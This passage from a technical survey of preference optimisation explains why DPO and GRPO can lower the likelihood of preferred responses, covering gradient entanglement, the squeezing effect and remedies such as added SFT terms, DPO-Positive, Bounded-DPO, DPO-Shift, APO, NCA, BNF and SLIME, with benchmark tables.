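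DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out requests were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain these drops.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, much like comparing "No" with "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences do not explain the drop in refusals. Pairs of the same type (two refusals or two harmful answers) tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, lowered the refusal rate, as training on the full data had.

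Razin and colleagues then compared two ways to prevent the damage: adding an SFT term on y+ to the DPO loss, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Both prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though they had chosen the SFT term's weight to maximise refusals on the training requests.

Filtering to 5% leaves only about 18 of the 370 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Filtering also shortens training, since a single pass in batches of 32, as the paper describes, would make one update instead of about twelve. Less training could explain part of the protection, but not the increase in refusals.

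The learning rate may have made the original damage worse. It was the highest that still reduced the loss over one pass, and 50 times the rate in the single-word experiments. Training on human-labeled refusals and harmful answers from other models made the preferred responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. That run used a fifth of the original learning rate, so the clearer contrast between responses may not fully explain the improvement.

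### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues explain displacement without reference to hidden embeddings. Write g₊ for ∇log π(y+|x) and g₋ for ∇log π(y−|x). A small training step on one pair changes the two log-likelihoods by approximately

- C(‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩) for y+
- C(⟨g₊, g₋⟩ − ‖g₋‖²) for y−

C is the step size times the weight that the loss gives to the pair. The gap changes by C‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative, but the change in each response's likelihood also depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The table gives the changes for invented gradients, with C = 1.

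| Length of g₊ | Length of g₋ | Cosine of the angle between them | Change in y+ | Change in y− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The likelihood of y+ can fall only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer in practice. The third row is also a concern for safety training, because an unsafe rejected response becomes more likely while the loss goes down.

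This explanation agrees with that of Razin and colleagues, who start from the same expression. When H₊ and H₋ replace g₊ and g₋, the condition for y+ to become less likely is that the CHES score is positive. In effect, the score estimates the entanglement without having to compute gradients.

The analysis also applies to losses other than DPO, because the loss function enters the expression only through C. As long as the loss is still widening the gap, as with DPO, IPO below its target and SLiC's hinge below its margin, the choice of loss affects how fast the likelihood of y+ changes but not in which direction. The hinge has zero gradient on pair B from the start, so it can't displace that pair directly.

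On a dataset of many pairs, the losses can still give different results because they weight the pairs differently. Razin and colleagues tested DPO and IPO but not the hinge loss. Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and its probability of "Yes" again rose, while Gemma-2B's probability of "No" fell by only 0.03. An SFT term with weight λ adds λ‖g₊‖² to the rate at which log π(y+|x) changes. This addition always pushes the likelihood of the preferred response up, which fits the earlier finding that SLiC-HF raised the likelihood of preferred summaries where DPO lowered it.

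The entanglement condition did not always predict the outcome. In the experiment with tweets, the correct answer became less likely under GPT-2 when both answers ended in the same words, although the measured gradients did not meet the condition for this decrease. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation caused the mismatch.

The other pairs in the dataset may also have contributed. In the theory of Razin and colleagues, a preferred word can become less likely because it is the rejected word for another prompt, as "Positive" was for every negative tweet. Even without such a conflict, training on a second prompt to prefer "Sure" to "Never" can also make "Sure" more likely on the first prompt, and the first prompt's preferred word, "Yes", less likely.

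### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes displacement to the squeezing effect described earlier, in which probability shifts to tokens that are already likely. For single-token predictions, the paper proves that the rejected token's probability falls and that the probability of the most likely other token rises. The effect tends to be stronger when the model is confident and the rejected token is already improbable.

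Preference datasets often contain responses written by people or other models, so both y+ and y− can be improbable under the model being trained. Lowering the probability of y− then raises the probability of the model's most likely continuation, and y+ can become less likely along with all the others.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the likelihoods of y+, y−, paraphrases of both and several kinds of unrelated text, all of which fell during DPO. The likelihood of the paraphrases of y+ fell faster than that of y+ itself, which suggests that the probability was not simply moving to other wordings of the same answer.

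The gain went to the tokens the model ranked highest. The log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in y+, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that puts this much probability on its top-ranked tokens is more likely to repeat itself.

If the problem comes from pushing down improbable responses, making y− more probable before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both y+ and y−, then applied DPO as usual. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a model trained with the ordinary procedure.

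| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on the worse answers did slight harm at first and paid off after DPO, although the judges disagreed about how much.

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing alone can't explain displacement. In the setting of the proof, where both responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding is frozen, the upward push on y+ always outweighs the squeeze. The single-word results are stronger evidence against the squeezing explanation. "No" was OLMo-1B's most likely answer, with probability 0.85, so pushing down "Never" should have made "No" more likely, but the probability of "No" collapsed and that of "Yes" rose.

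The objection is weaker for long responses, because the pushes on y+ and y− no longer offset each other directly after the point where the responses first differ. In that case the two accounts are compatible, since entanglement describes when y+ becomes less likely and squeezing describes which tokens gain probability. Ren and Sutherland also consider the two analyses consistent.

Two later papers refine the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already very unlikely. The DPO loss on such pairs can be small while the gradient on y− remains large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where pushing down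 the rejected response's likelihood makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest. The paper treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon, which does not fit the case of "No" and "Never".

Using the model's own responses should reduce squeezing, because the model assigns them higher probability. But the refusal experiment used the models' own answers and still produced severe displacement, so similarity between the preferred and dispreferred responses can be enough to cause it.

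### When a fall is harmless or expected

Many developers have used DPO to make models better at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer from this that displacement is often benign in that setting. A request for advice, for example, has many good answers, so a model can shift probability from one to another without giving worse advice.

Some of the fall may also undo earlier training. The model is usually trained with SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, which raises their likelihood above that of equally good answers it was not trained on. Ren and Sutherland found that the likelihoods fell more steeply during DPO after a longer SFT stage.

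The preferred response may also deserve to fall, since it may be mediocre itself. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1. The RLHF optimum is then:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 10% | 55% |
| Fair | 1 | 45% | 33% |
| Poor | 0 | 45% | 12% |

When the fair answer is paired with the poor one, the fair answer is y+, even though the best possible model makes it less likely. But training on that pair does not ensure that the probability moves to the excellent answer rather than to one worse than both. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also consider the ideal behaviour unclear when both responses come from a model still in training.

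A stronger claim is that DPO must lower the likelihood of preferred responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument for this from earlier work, which equates the average log ratio between the trained and reference models with a KL divergence. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, responses sampled from the reference model can't become more likely on average.

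The average log-likelihood of preferred responses can rise, however, because judges select them rather than drawing them at random. In the earlier example, the reference model splits its probability 50/50 between two answers and the trained model splits it 90/10. The average log-likelihood of random samples from the reference falls by 0.51 nats, but that of preferred answers rises by 0.37 nats if judges pick the better answer 90% of the time. The increases in the groups with low CHES scores also show that the likelihood of preferred responses does not always fall.

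A fall in the likelihood of y+ is most worrying when few answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues count DPO's reported drops in performance on mathematics benchmarks as catastrophic displacement, because almost any other answer to a mathematics problem is wrong. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues add that the likelihood of y+ should at least not fall when y+ is a human demonstration or comes from a much stronger model that the developer wants to imitate.

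### Negative examples in online reinforcement learning

Displacement also occurs in training without preference pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for teaching models to reason, samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update raises the likelihood of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

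*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to a contrast between correct and wrong answers. The weight on each answer depends on how many are correct. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one 0.58. With six correct, the weights are reversed, so each of the two wrong answers gets a stronger push than each correct one.

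Deng and colleagues measured the effect on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they made a single update, recorded the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers, and then reset the model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to many questions became less likely. In the two Qwen models, many became only slightly more likely. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, which is broader than the original term, likelihood displacement, because it includes small increases.

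Removing GRPO's push against wrong answers usually made the likelihood of correct answers rise much more. The most harmful wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so the update penalised reasoning that the correct answers shared. This matches the role of similarity in the CHES score. Because GRPO trains on the model's own fresh samples, these results are further evidence that such sampling does not prevent displacement.

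Yet penalizing wrong answers was still useful. Without it, the likelihood of correct answers rose less for some questions, and training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct answers alone lowered its average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues therefore keep the wrong answers and reduce the penalty only on the tokens that most lower the likelihood of correct ones. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models with up to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* derives a similar score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

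Displacement can do more harm when a model uses tools over many steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied GRPO for models that call a search engine. Displacement built up over training, gradients grew and training eventually collapsed. The paper gives two conditions under which wrong responses lower the likelihood of correct ones: the wrong responses are improbable under the model, as in the squeezing account, and their embeddings are similar to those of correct responses, as in the account of Razin and colleagues.

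## Added terms that protect fluency

A loss on the likelihood gap does not constrain the absolute likelihoods. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a prompt that has three possible answers, where the data only include comparisons between a and b.

| Answer | True reward | Reference model | A possible DPO result | With SFT loss on a |
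|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (preferred) | 1 | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| b (dispreferred) | 0.5 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| c (not in the data) | 0 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

The DPO loss reaches its minimum once b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is split between a and c. In the table, DPO fits the label perfectly, but the average reward drops from 0.675 under the reference model to 0.5.

The remedies all make the loss depend on at least one absolute likelihood. If r₊ and r₋ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋). When the log-likelihood of pair A's preferred response falls from −22 to −30 and that of its rejected response falls from −20 to −40, r₊ is −0.8 and r₋ is −2.0 at β = 0.1.

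### SFT loss on the preferred response

The most common remedy adds SFT loss on y+, as SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO also do. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

−log σ(r₊ − r₋) − α log π(y+|x)/|y+|

where |y+| is the number of tokens in y+. They sampled 20 solutions per problem for MATH and 30 for the other two benchmarks from Llama-2-70B-Chat, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. After tuning, they set α to 1 and β to 0.1. The table shows accuracy after one round of training on two mathematics benchmarks and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

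| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on y+ | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on y+, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with SFT loss | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

On each benchmark, the combined loss raised accuracy by at least the sum of the separate gains from SFT and DPO. Running SFT before DPO did not have this effect. Further rounds, each with new samples from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K, 20.8% on MATH and 86.7% on ARC-Challenge.

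On GSM8K, DPO alone made the correct solutions less likely, and adding the SFT term made them more likely. On the other two benchmarks, DPO left their likelihood almost unchanged and the SFT term still helped, so preventing displacement can't be the term's only benefit. Pang and colleagues also caution that they tested only tasks with a clear right answer, and mostly used the model's own solutions.

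*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) added SFT loss with a weight of 0.2 to its DPO stage to preserve the format of responses and keep preferred responses from becoming less likely. It also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the DPO loss, because the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly when they were included. Like the JSON brackets described earlier, an end token appears in both the preferred and rejected responses, and its two gradients need not cancel. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) tried SFT weights of 0.5 and 1 for an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers, and settled on 1.

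#### SFT loss as protection against overoptimisation

Liu and colleagues derive the SFT term by accounting for errors in the reward function. A reward function that fits a finite set of labels can still be far too high for responses unlike any in the data, and a model trained to maximise it will learn to produce them. They therefore look for the model that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well. They measure a model's reward relative to that of a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data.

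The derivation of DPO already contains what is needed to turn this into a loss:

1. Under a reward function r, the best achievable value of the RLHF objective is β log Z(x).
2. Subtracting the average reward of the baseline responses y_b leaves β log Z(x) − average of r(x, y_b).
3. Replacing r with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x) cancels Z(x) and leaves −β × average of log[π(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x)].

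Because the reference model is fixed, the last expression is the SFT loss on the baseline responses plus a constant. Minimising it together with the DPO loss gives the combined objective. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting model is nearly as good as any model whose typical responses are well covered by the data. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

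They also point out that β changes only the size of DPO's gradient on a pair, while the SFT term changes its direction. This agrees with the earlier analysis of gradient entanglement. But an SFT term isn't always the best remedy. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering out pairs with high CHES scores worked better.

#### When the SFT term becomes too strong

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the combined loss for a reference model that gives y+ a probability of 40% and y− 10%. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss still depends mainly on y−, as in DPO. At α = 1, it favours both raising y+ and lowering y−. At α = 10, the SFT term dominates and pulls the model far from the reference. For a single pair, the loss has the same minimum for any positive α, with all probability on y+, so α affects the path training takes and how far it gets.

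At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term outweighs DPO's push on y+ at least tenfold if the SFT loss is summed over tokens. Pang and colleagues average it instead, so for a 200-token solution its push is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. It overtakes DPO only after the log-likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses has widened by 29 nats. The same α can therefore produce a mild correction or something close to plain SFT.

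Even a strong SFT term protects fluency only if the preferred responses suit the model. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferred responses from other models, its answers grew by about 12,700 characters on average, and many of them probably never ended properly.

### DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to correct DPO only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As Cho and colleagues present it, the loss is

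−log σ(r₊ − r₋ − λ max(0, −r₊))

When r₊ is positive, this loss is the same as the DPO loss. When r₊ is negative, the input to the logistic function becomes (1 + λ)r₊ − r₋, so the loss pushes y+ up 1 + λ times as hard as it pushes y− down. In the gradient entanglement example, where y+ fell at a rate of 0.6, any λ above 0.6 would make y+ rise again.

When pair A moves to −30 and −40, the loss with λ = 1 is 0.513, compared with 0.263 under DPO. This is still below the starting value of 0.693, so DPO-Positive with a small λ can reward displacement. With λ = 5, the loss is 2.86.

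Cho and colleagues correctly object that the loss still goes to zero if y− loses all its probability, even if y+ has become less likely. They also say that the penalty is substantial only when the probability of y+ is near zero, but this claim comes from looking at raw probabilities. The extra push on log π(y+|x) applies as soon as y+ falls below its starting likelihood.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from y−. It replaces π(y−|x) in the DPO loss with the mixture

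c π(y−|x) + (1 − c) π_ref(y−|x), with c between 0 and 1

The mixture in Bounded-DPO can never fall below (1 − c) times the reference probability. With c = 0.5, even removing y− completely counts as a fall of only 0.69 nats, so nearly all further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the likelihood of y+. The push on y− also fades quickly, to 12% of DPO's once y− is 2 nats below its reference log-likelihood. An unlikelihood penalty fades similarly, but Bounded-DPO measures the fall relative to the reference model, so it also works on whole responses with tiny probabilities.

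The bound on y− also limits how far the probability of y+ can fall. If training starts at the reference model and the loss on a pair never rises, π(y+|x) stays at or above (1 − c)π_ref(y+|x). With c = 0.5, y+ can lose at most half its probability. This guarantee covers training on a single pair, but it may not hold for every pair in a dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

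### DPO-Shift

A simpler change is to give the rejected response less weight throughout training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use

−log σ(r₊ − f r₋), with f between 0 and 1

Lowering both log-likelihoods by the same amount now raises the loss. At f = 0.95 and β = 0.1, if both fall by 100 nats, the input to the logistic function falls by 0.5. If f were above 1, lowering both equally would reduce the loss instead. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

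When two responses are very similar, a weight of f = 0.95 on the y− gradient can change whether y+ rises or falls, because the updates that raise y+ and lower y− nearly cancel in their effect on y+. Suppose the gradients g₊ and g₋ have lengths 1 and 1.05 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98. Under DPO, the log-likelihood of y+ falls at a rate of 1.05 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.029. With f = 0.95, it rises at a rate of 1 − 0.95 × 1.029 ≈ 0.022.

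The cost is a smaller gap. Compared with a DPO step, one step of DPO-Shift changes the two quantities by amounts proportional to

- (1 − f)⟨g₊, g₋⟩ for the log-likelihood of y+
- (1 − f)(⟨g₊, g₋⟩ − ‖g₋‖²) for the gap

Yang and colleagues measured these terms for Llama 3-8B on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The term for y+ was positive in 71.4% of pairs, and the term for the gap was negative in 81.7%. DPO-Shift therefore usually makes preferred responses more likely and the gap smaller, and a smaller f strengthens both effects.

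The experiments also measured fluency separately from preference fit. With f = 0.95, preferred responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. There was no matching improvement in scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
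| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

A large drop in perplexity on y+ thus had almost no effect on the judged quality of the answers. With f = 0.5, quality was clearly worse. On Qwen, no fixed f beat DPO, though raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge was also told to reward closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that raises the likelihood of such answers.

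### Anchored preference optimisation

The remedies so far assume that y+ should become more likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, dispute this. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, training it towards a preferred answer worth 8 can make it worse. They estimate that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They therefore propose two losses:

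- APO-zero: −σ(r₊) + σ(r₋), for preferred responses better than the model's own
- APO-down: σ(r₊) − σ(r₊ − r₋), for preferred responses worse than the model's own

APO-zero pushes y+ up and y− down, and each push fades as that response moves away from its starting likelihood. At the start, the two pushes are equal, so the gradient has the same direction as DPO's and y+ can still fall. The correction comes later, when the pushes become unequal. In pair A's displaced state, y− has moved further than y+, so the push on y+ is twice as strong as the push on y−.

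At first, APO-down lowers only y−, because its two pushes on y+ cancel. As the gap widens, it begins to lower y+ as well.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before training. Each change is averaged over 18 checkpoints.

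| Source of the pairs | DPO | SFT on y+ | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from other models | −0.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Two answers from the model itself | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| The model's answer and a light revision by GPT-4-turbo | −1.7 | −0.9 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| The model's answer and a new one by GPT-4-turbo | −6.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and third rows fit the theory, since APO-down was best when the preferred answers were mostly weaker and APO-zero was best when they were improved versions of the model's own answers. The last row doesn't fit. Its preferred answers also came from a stronger model, but APO-zero made the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between independently written answers, which a contrastive loss also learns. They recommend APO-zero for the second row because its best checkpoint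 gained 4.65 points against 3.65, but APO-down did better on average.

On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first, then like APO-down for most of training. Stopping DPO early may therefore produce a quite different model from letting it run.

### Noise contrastive alignment

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) gives each response its own target. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from a classification task. A single response comes with equal chance from the reference model or from the RLHF optimum, and a classifier has to guess which. The correct probability for the optimum is σ(r), provided that r is exactly β times the log-likelihood ratio with β set to 1, with no free constant. For a preference pair, with β reintroduced as a scale, this leads to the loss

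−log σ(r₊) − ½ log σ(−r₊) − ½ log σ(−r₋)

The first two terms pull r₊ towards log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of r₋. At β = 0.1, the target for y+ is 6.9 nats above its reference log-likelihood. The last term lowers the likelihood of y−, with a gradient that shrinks as y− becomes less likely.

The next table compares the losses on pair A at β = 0.1. Each entry gives the upward push on log π(y+|x), followed by the downward push on log π(y−|x).

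| Loss | At the start | After the fall to −30 and −40 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050, 0.050 | 0.023, 0.023 |
| DPO with averaged SFT loss, α = 1 | 0.100, 0.050 | 0.073, 0.023 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.050, 0.050 | 0.080, 0.040 |
| Bounded-DPO, c = 0.5 | 0.050, 0.025 | 0.068, 0.000 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.050, 0.048 | 0.025, 0.024 |
| APO-zero | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.021, 0.011 |
| NCA | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.053, 0.006 |

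NCA starts in the same direction as DPO, but once the likelihood of y+ has fallen, it pushes on y+ nine times as hard as on y−. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, NCA raised the likelihood of preferred responses, while DPO lowered it.

They trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. The average score on eight reasoning benchmarks was:

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
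|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

About 86% of the smaller model's large gain came from two sets of simple word problems, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 28.1 to 26.8. The smaller model had also not gone through SFT on UltraInteract's preferred responses, so NCA may have helped partly by teaching it those responses, as SFT would have done. The larger model had gone through that SFT, and NCA added only 1.6 points. NCA's clearer benefit there was avoiding the 6.2-point drop seen with DPO.

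Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may be the better choice for ordinary instructions. These prompts have many good answers, so there is less reason to stay close to the preferred one.

### Bidirectional negative feedback

DPO's push on y− fades only as the gap between whole responses widens. This limits the push only weakly when the two responses are nearly identical, as they often are in mathematics. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two solutions differ in one digit. The model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, but the gap in log-probability is only 2.8 nats. If the reference model's gap was zero, DPO's weight at β = 0.1 has fallen by just 14%.

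Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss puts the brake on each token instead. Let p be a token's current probability and p_ref its probability under the reference model. The force on the token's score, before division by the response's length, is

- 1 − p if p is at least p_ref
- p(1 − p_ref)/p_ref if p is below p_ref

The force points up for tokens in preferred responses and down for tokens in rejected ones. It is largest at p = p_ref, where training starts, and shrinks as p moves away from p_ref in either direction. For a preferred token that gains probability, the force is the same as in SFT. For a rejected token that loses probability, the force is the unlikelihood force, p, times the constant (1 − p_ref)/p_ref. The next table shows the effect on a rejected token that starts at 1%.

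| Probability | Minimising log p | Unlikelihood | BNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

BNF thus begins as strongly as minimising log p and fades like unlikelihood training. It also barely pushes down ordinary grammatical words. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the word "of" has a probability of 0.99, and BNF would push it down with force 0.01, where unlikelihood training uses 0.99. BNF has no β or margin to tune, but it requires the reference model's probability for every token.

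Mao and colleagues compared BNF with existing methods on chat and reasoning. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is another loss that scores responses separately, by comparing each implicit reward with the current KL divergence.

| Training | Arena-Hard, length-adjusted win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 78.5% |
| DPO | 60.4% | 70.5% |
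| SimPO | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| SLiC-HF | 49.1% | 66.6% |
| CPO | 44.6% | 79.2% |
| KTO | 45.4% | 78.8% |
| BNF | 54.8% | 77.0% |

CPO preserved the model's mathematical ability but improved chat the least, while DPO improved chat the most but reduced mathematical ability. BNF came closest to preserving mathematical ability while also improving chat. Adding an SFT term does not guarantee that mathematical ability is preserved, since SLiC-HF includes one and its GSM8K score still fell by 12 points.

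BNF had less of an advantage on the other models. On Mistral-7B, it scored 39.7% on GSM8K, below DPO (42.2%) and the untrained model (42.7%), though it beat DPO on Arena-Hard, 35.2% to 29.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, BNF and DPO scored nearly the same on both tests.

BNF also worked without paired responses. When Mao and colleagues removed one response from every pair, Llama still reached 49.3% on Arena-Hard, and its GSM8K score rose to 80.1%. Halving the number of responses may itself have helped on GSM8K, because it reduced the amount of preference training.

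### SLIME's floor under rejected tokens

*SLIME* combines its softened hinge with two added terms and no reference model. One is SFT loss on y+ with a weight of 0.1. The other is a penalty on rejected tokens that become too unlikely:

0.1 × average over the tokens of y− of softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5

Here softplus(u) is log(1 + e^u), which is close to zero when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above zero. The penalty hardly affects a token with a probability of 0.9 but grows steeply as the probability falls. Before averaging over tokens, the gradient pushing log p up has a magnitude of 0.01 at a probability of 0.9, 0.29 at 0.1, 1.5 at 0.01 and 3.4 at 0.001.

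For a badly ordered pair, the hinge pushes the likelihood of rejected tokens down with a force of about 1. If the hinge also uses average log-likelihoods, as in the paper's appendix, this force balances the floor's upward push at a token probability of about 2%. Rejected tokens below that level become more likely, even if they are the tokens that made the response bad. The floor therefore acts like a weak SFT loss on y−, concentrated on its least likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland used SFT on both responses before DPO for a similar purpose.

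The appendix averages per token, which also changes the meaning of the margin. A margin of 1.5 nats per token requires y− to have about 4.5 times the perplexity of y+, which is far stricter than requiring a gap of 1.5 nats between whole responses.

The experiments trained three small models on UltraFeedback. Each entry gives the MT-Bench score, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Training | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
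|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.56, 7.5% | 5.40, 32.1% | 4.71, 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92, 11.1% | 5.30, 39.0% | 5.15, 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22, 7.6% | 5.72, 25.8% | 5.03, 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49, 9.7% | 5.93, 39.8% | 6.15, 13.1% |

SLIME led on MT-Bench throughout, but its Arena-Hard results were within the error margins of DPO's, and DPO scored higher on Llama. SimPO's collapse on Gemma may be due to its settings, since the experimenters used the same SimPO configuration for all models.

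Removing one part of the loss at a time on Gemma gave these results:

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1% |
| Without SFT loss on y+ | 5.21 | 11.1% |
| Without the floor under y− | 5.74 | 12.1% |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2% |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4% |

The SFT term mattered most, and without it SLIME was about as good as DPO. The floor's contribution is less certain, because changing its exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the MT-Bench score about as much as removing the floor did. The paper attributes the floor's benefit to better fluency, but it reports neither perplexity nor repetition, so the experiment can't show whether the floor improved fluency or preference fit.

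### Penalising the reference model's greedy answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third response to each pair, the answer y_g that the reference model produces by greedy decoding, and lowers its likelihood. The method shares the abbreviation DPOP with DPO-Positive, an unrelated method that supports y+.

The penalty applies only when the raw likelihood gap is negative, and in the best version its weight is proportional to the size of the gap. Pair A would get a weight of 2 and pair B none. Since the raw gap depends on length, the penalty will apply more often when the preferred response is longer.

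Sun tried three penalties on y_g. With p̄ for one divided by the perplexity of y_g, they are:

- Unlikelihood: the average of −log(1 − p) over the tokens
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO): (2/β) log(1 + [π(y_g|x)/π_ref(y_g|x)]^β)
- SimNPO: (2/β) log(1 + e^γ p̄^β)

Only the first is an unlikelihood term. Like that term, SimNPO, a version of NPO without a reference model, pushes less as the answer becomes improbable. At β = γ = 1, its push on the average log-likelihood is 1.3 when p̄ is 0.7 and 0.05 when p̄ is 0.01. But because SimNPO lowers the answer's average log-likelihood, it barely lowers the probability of tokens that are almost certain, whereas the unlikelihood penalty pushes hardest on those tokens, which are common in greedy answers.

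This may explain the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Penalty weight | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 41.84% |
| DPO with unlikelihood | 0.01 | 41.36% |
| DPO with NPO | 0.01 | 43.94% |
| DPO with SimNPO | 1 | 46.35% |
| SimPO | – | 44.01% |

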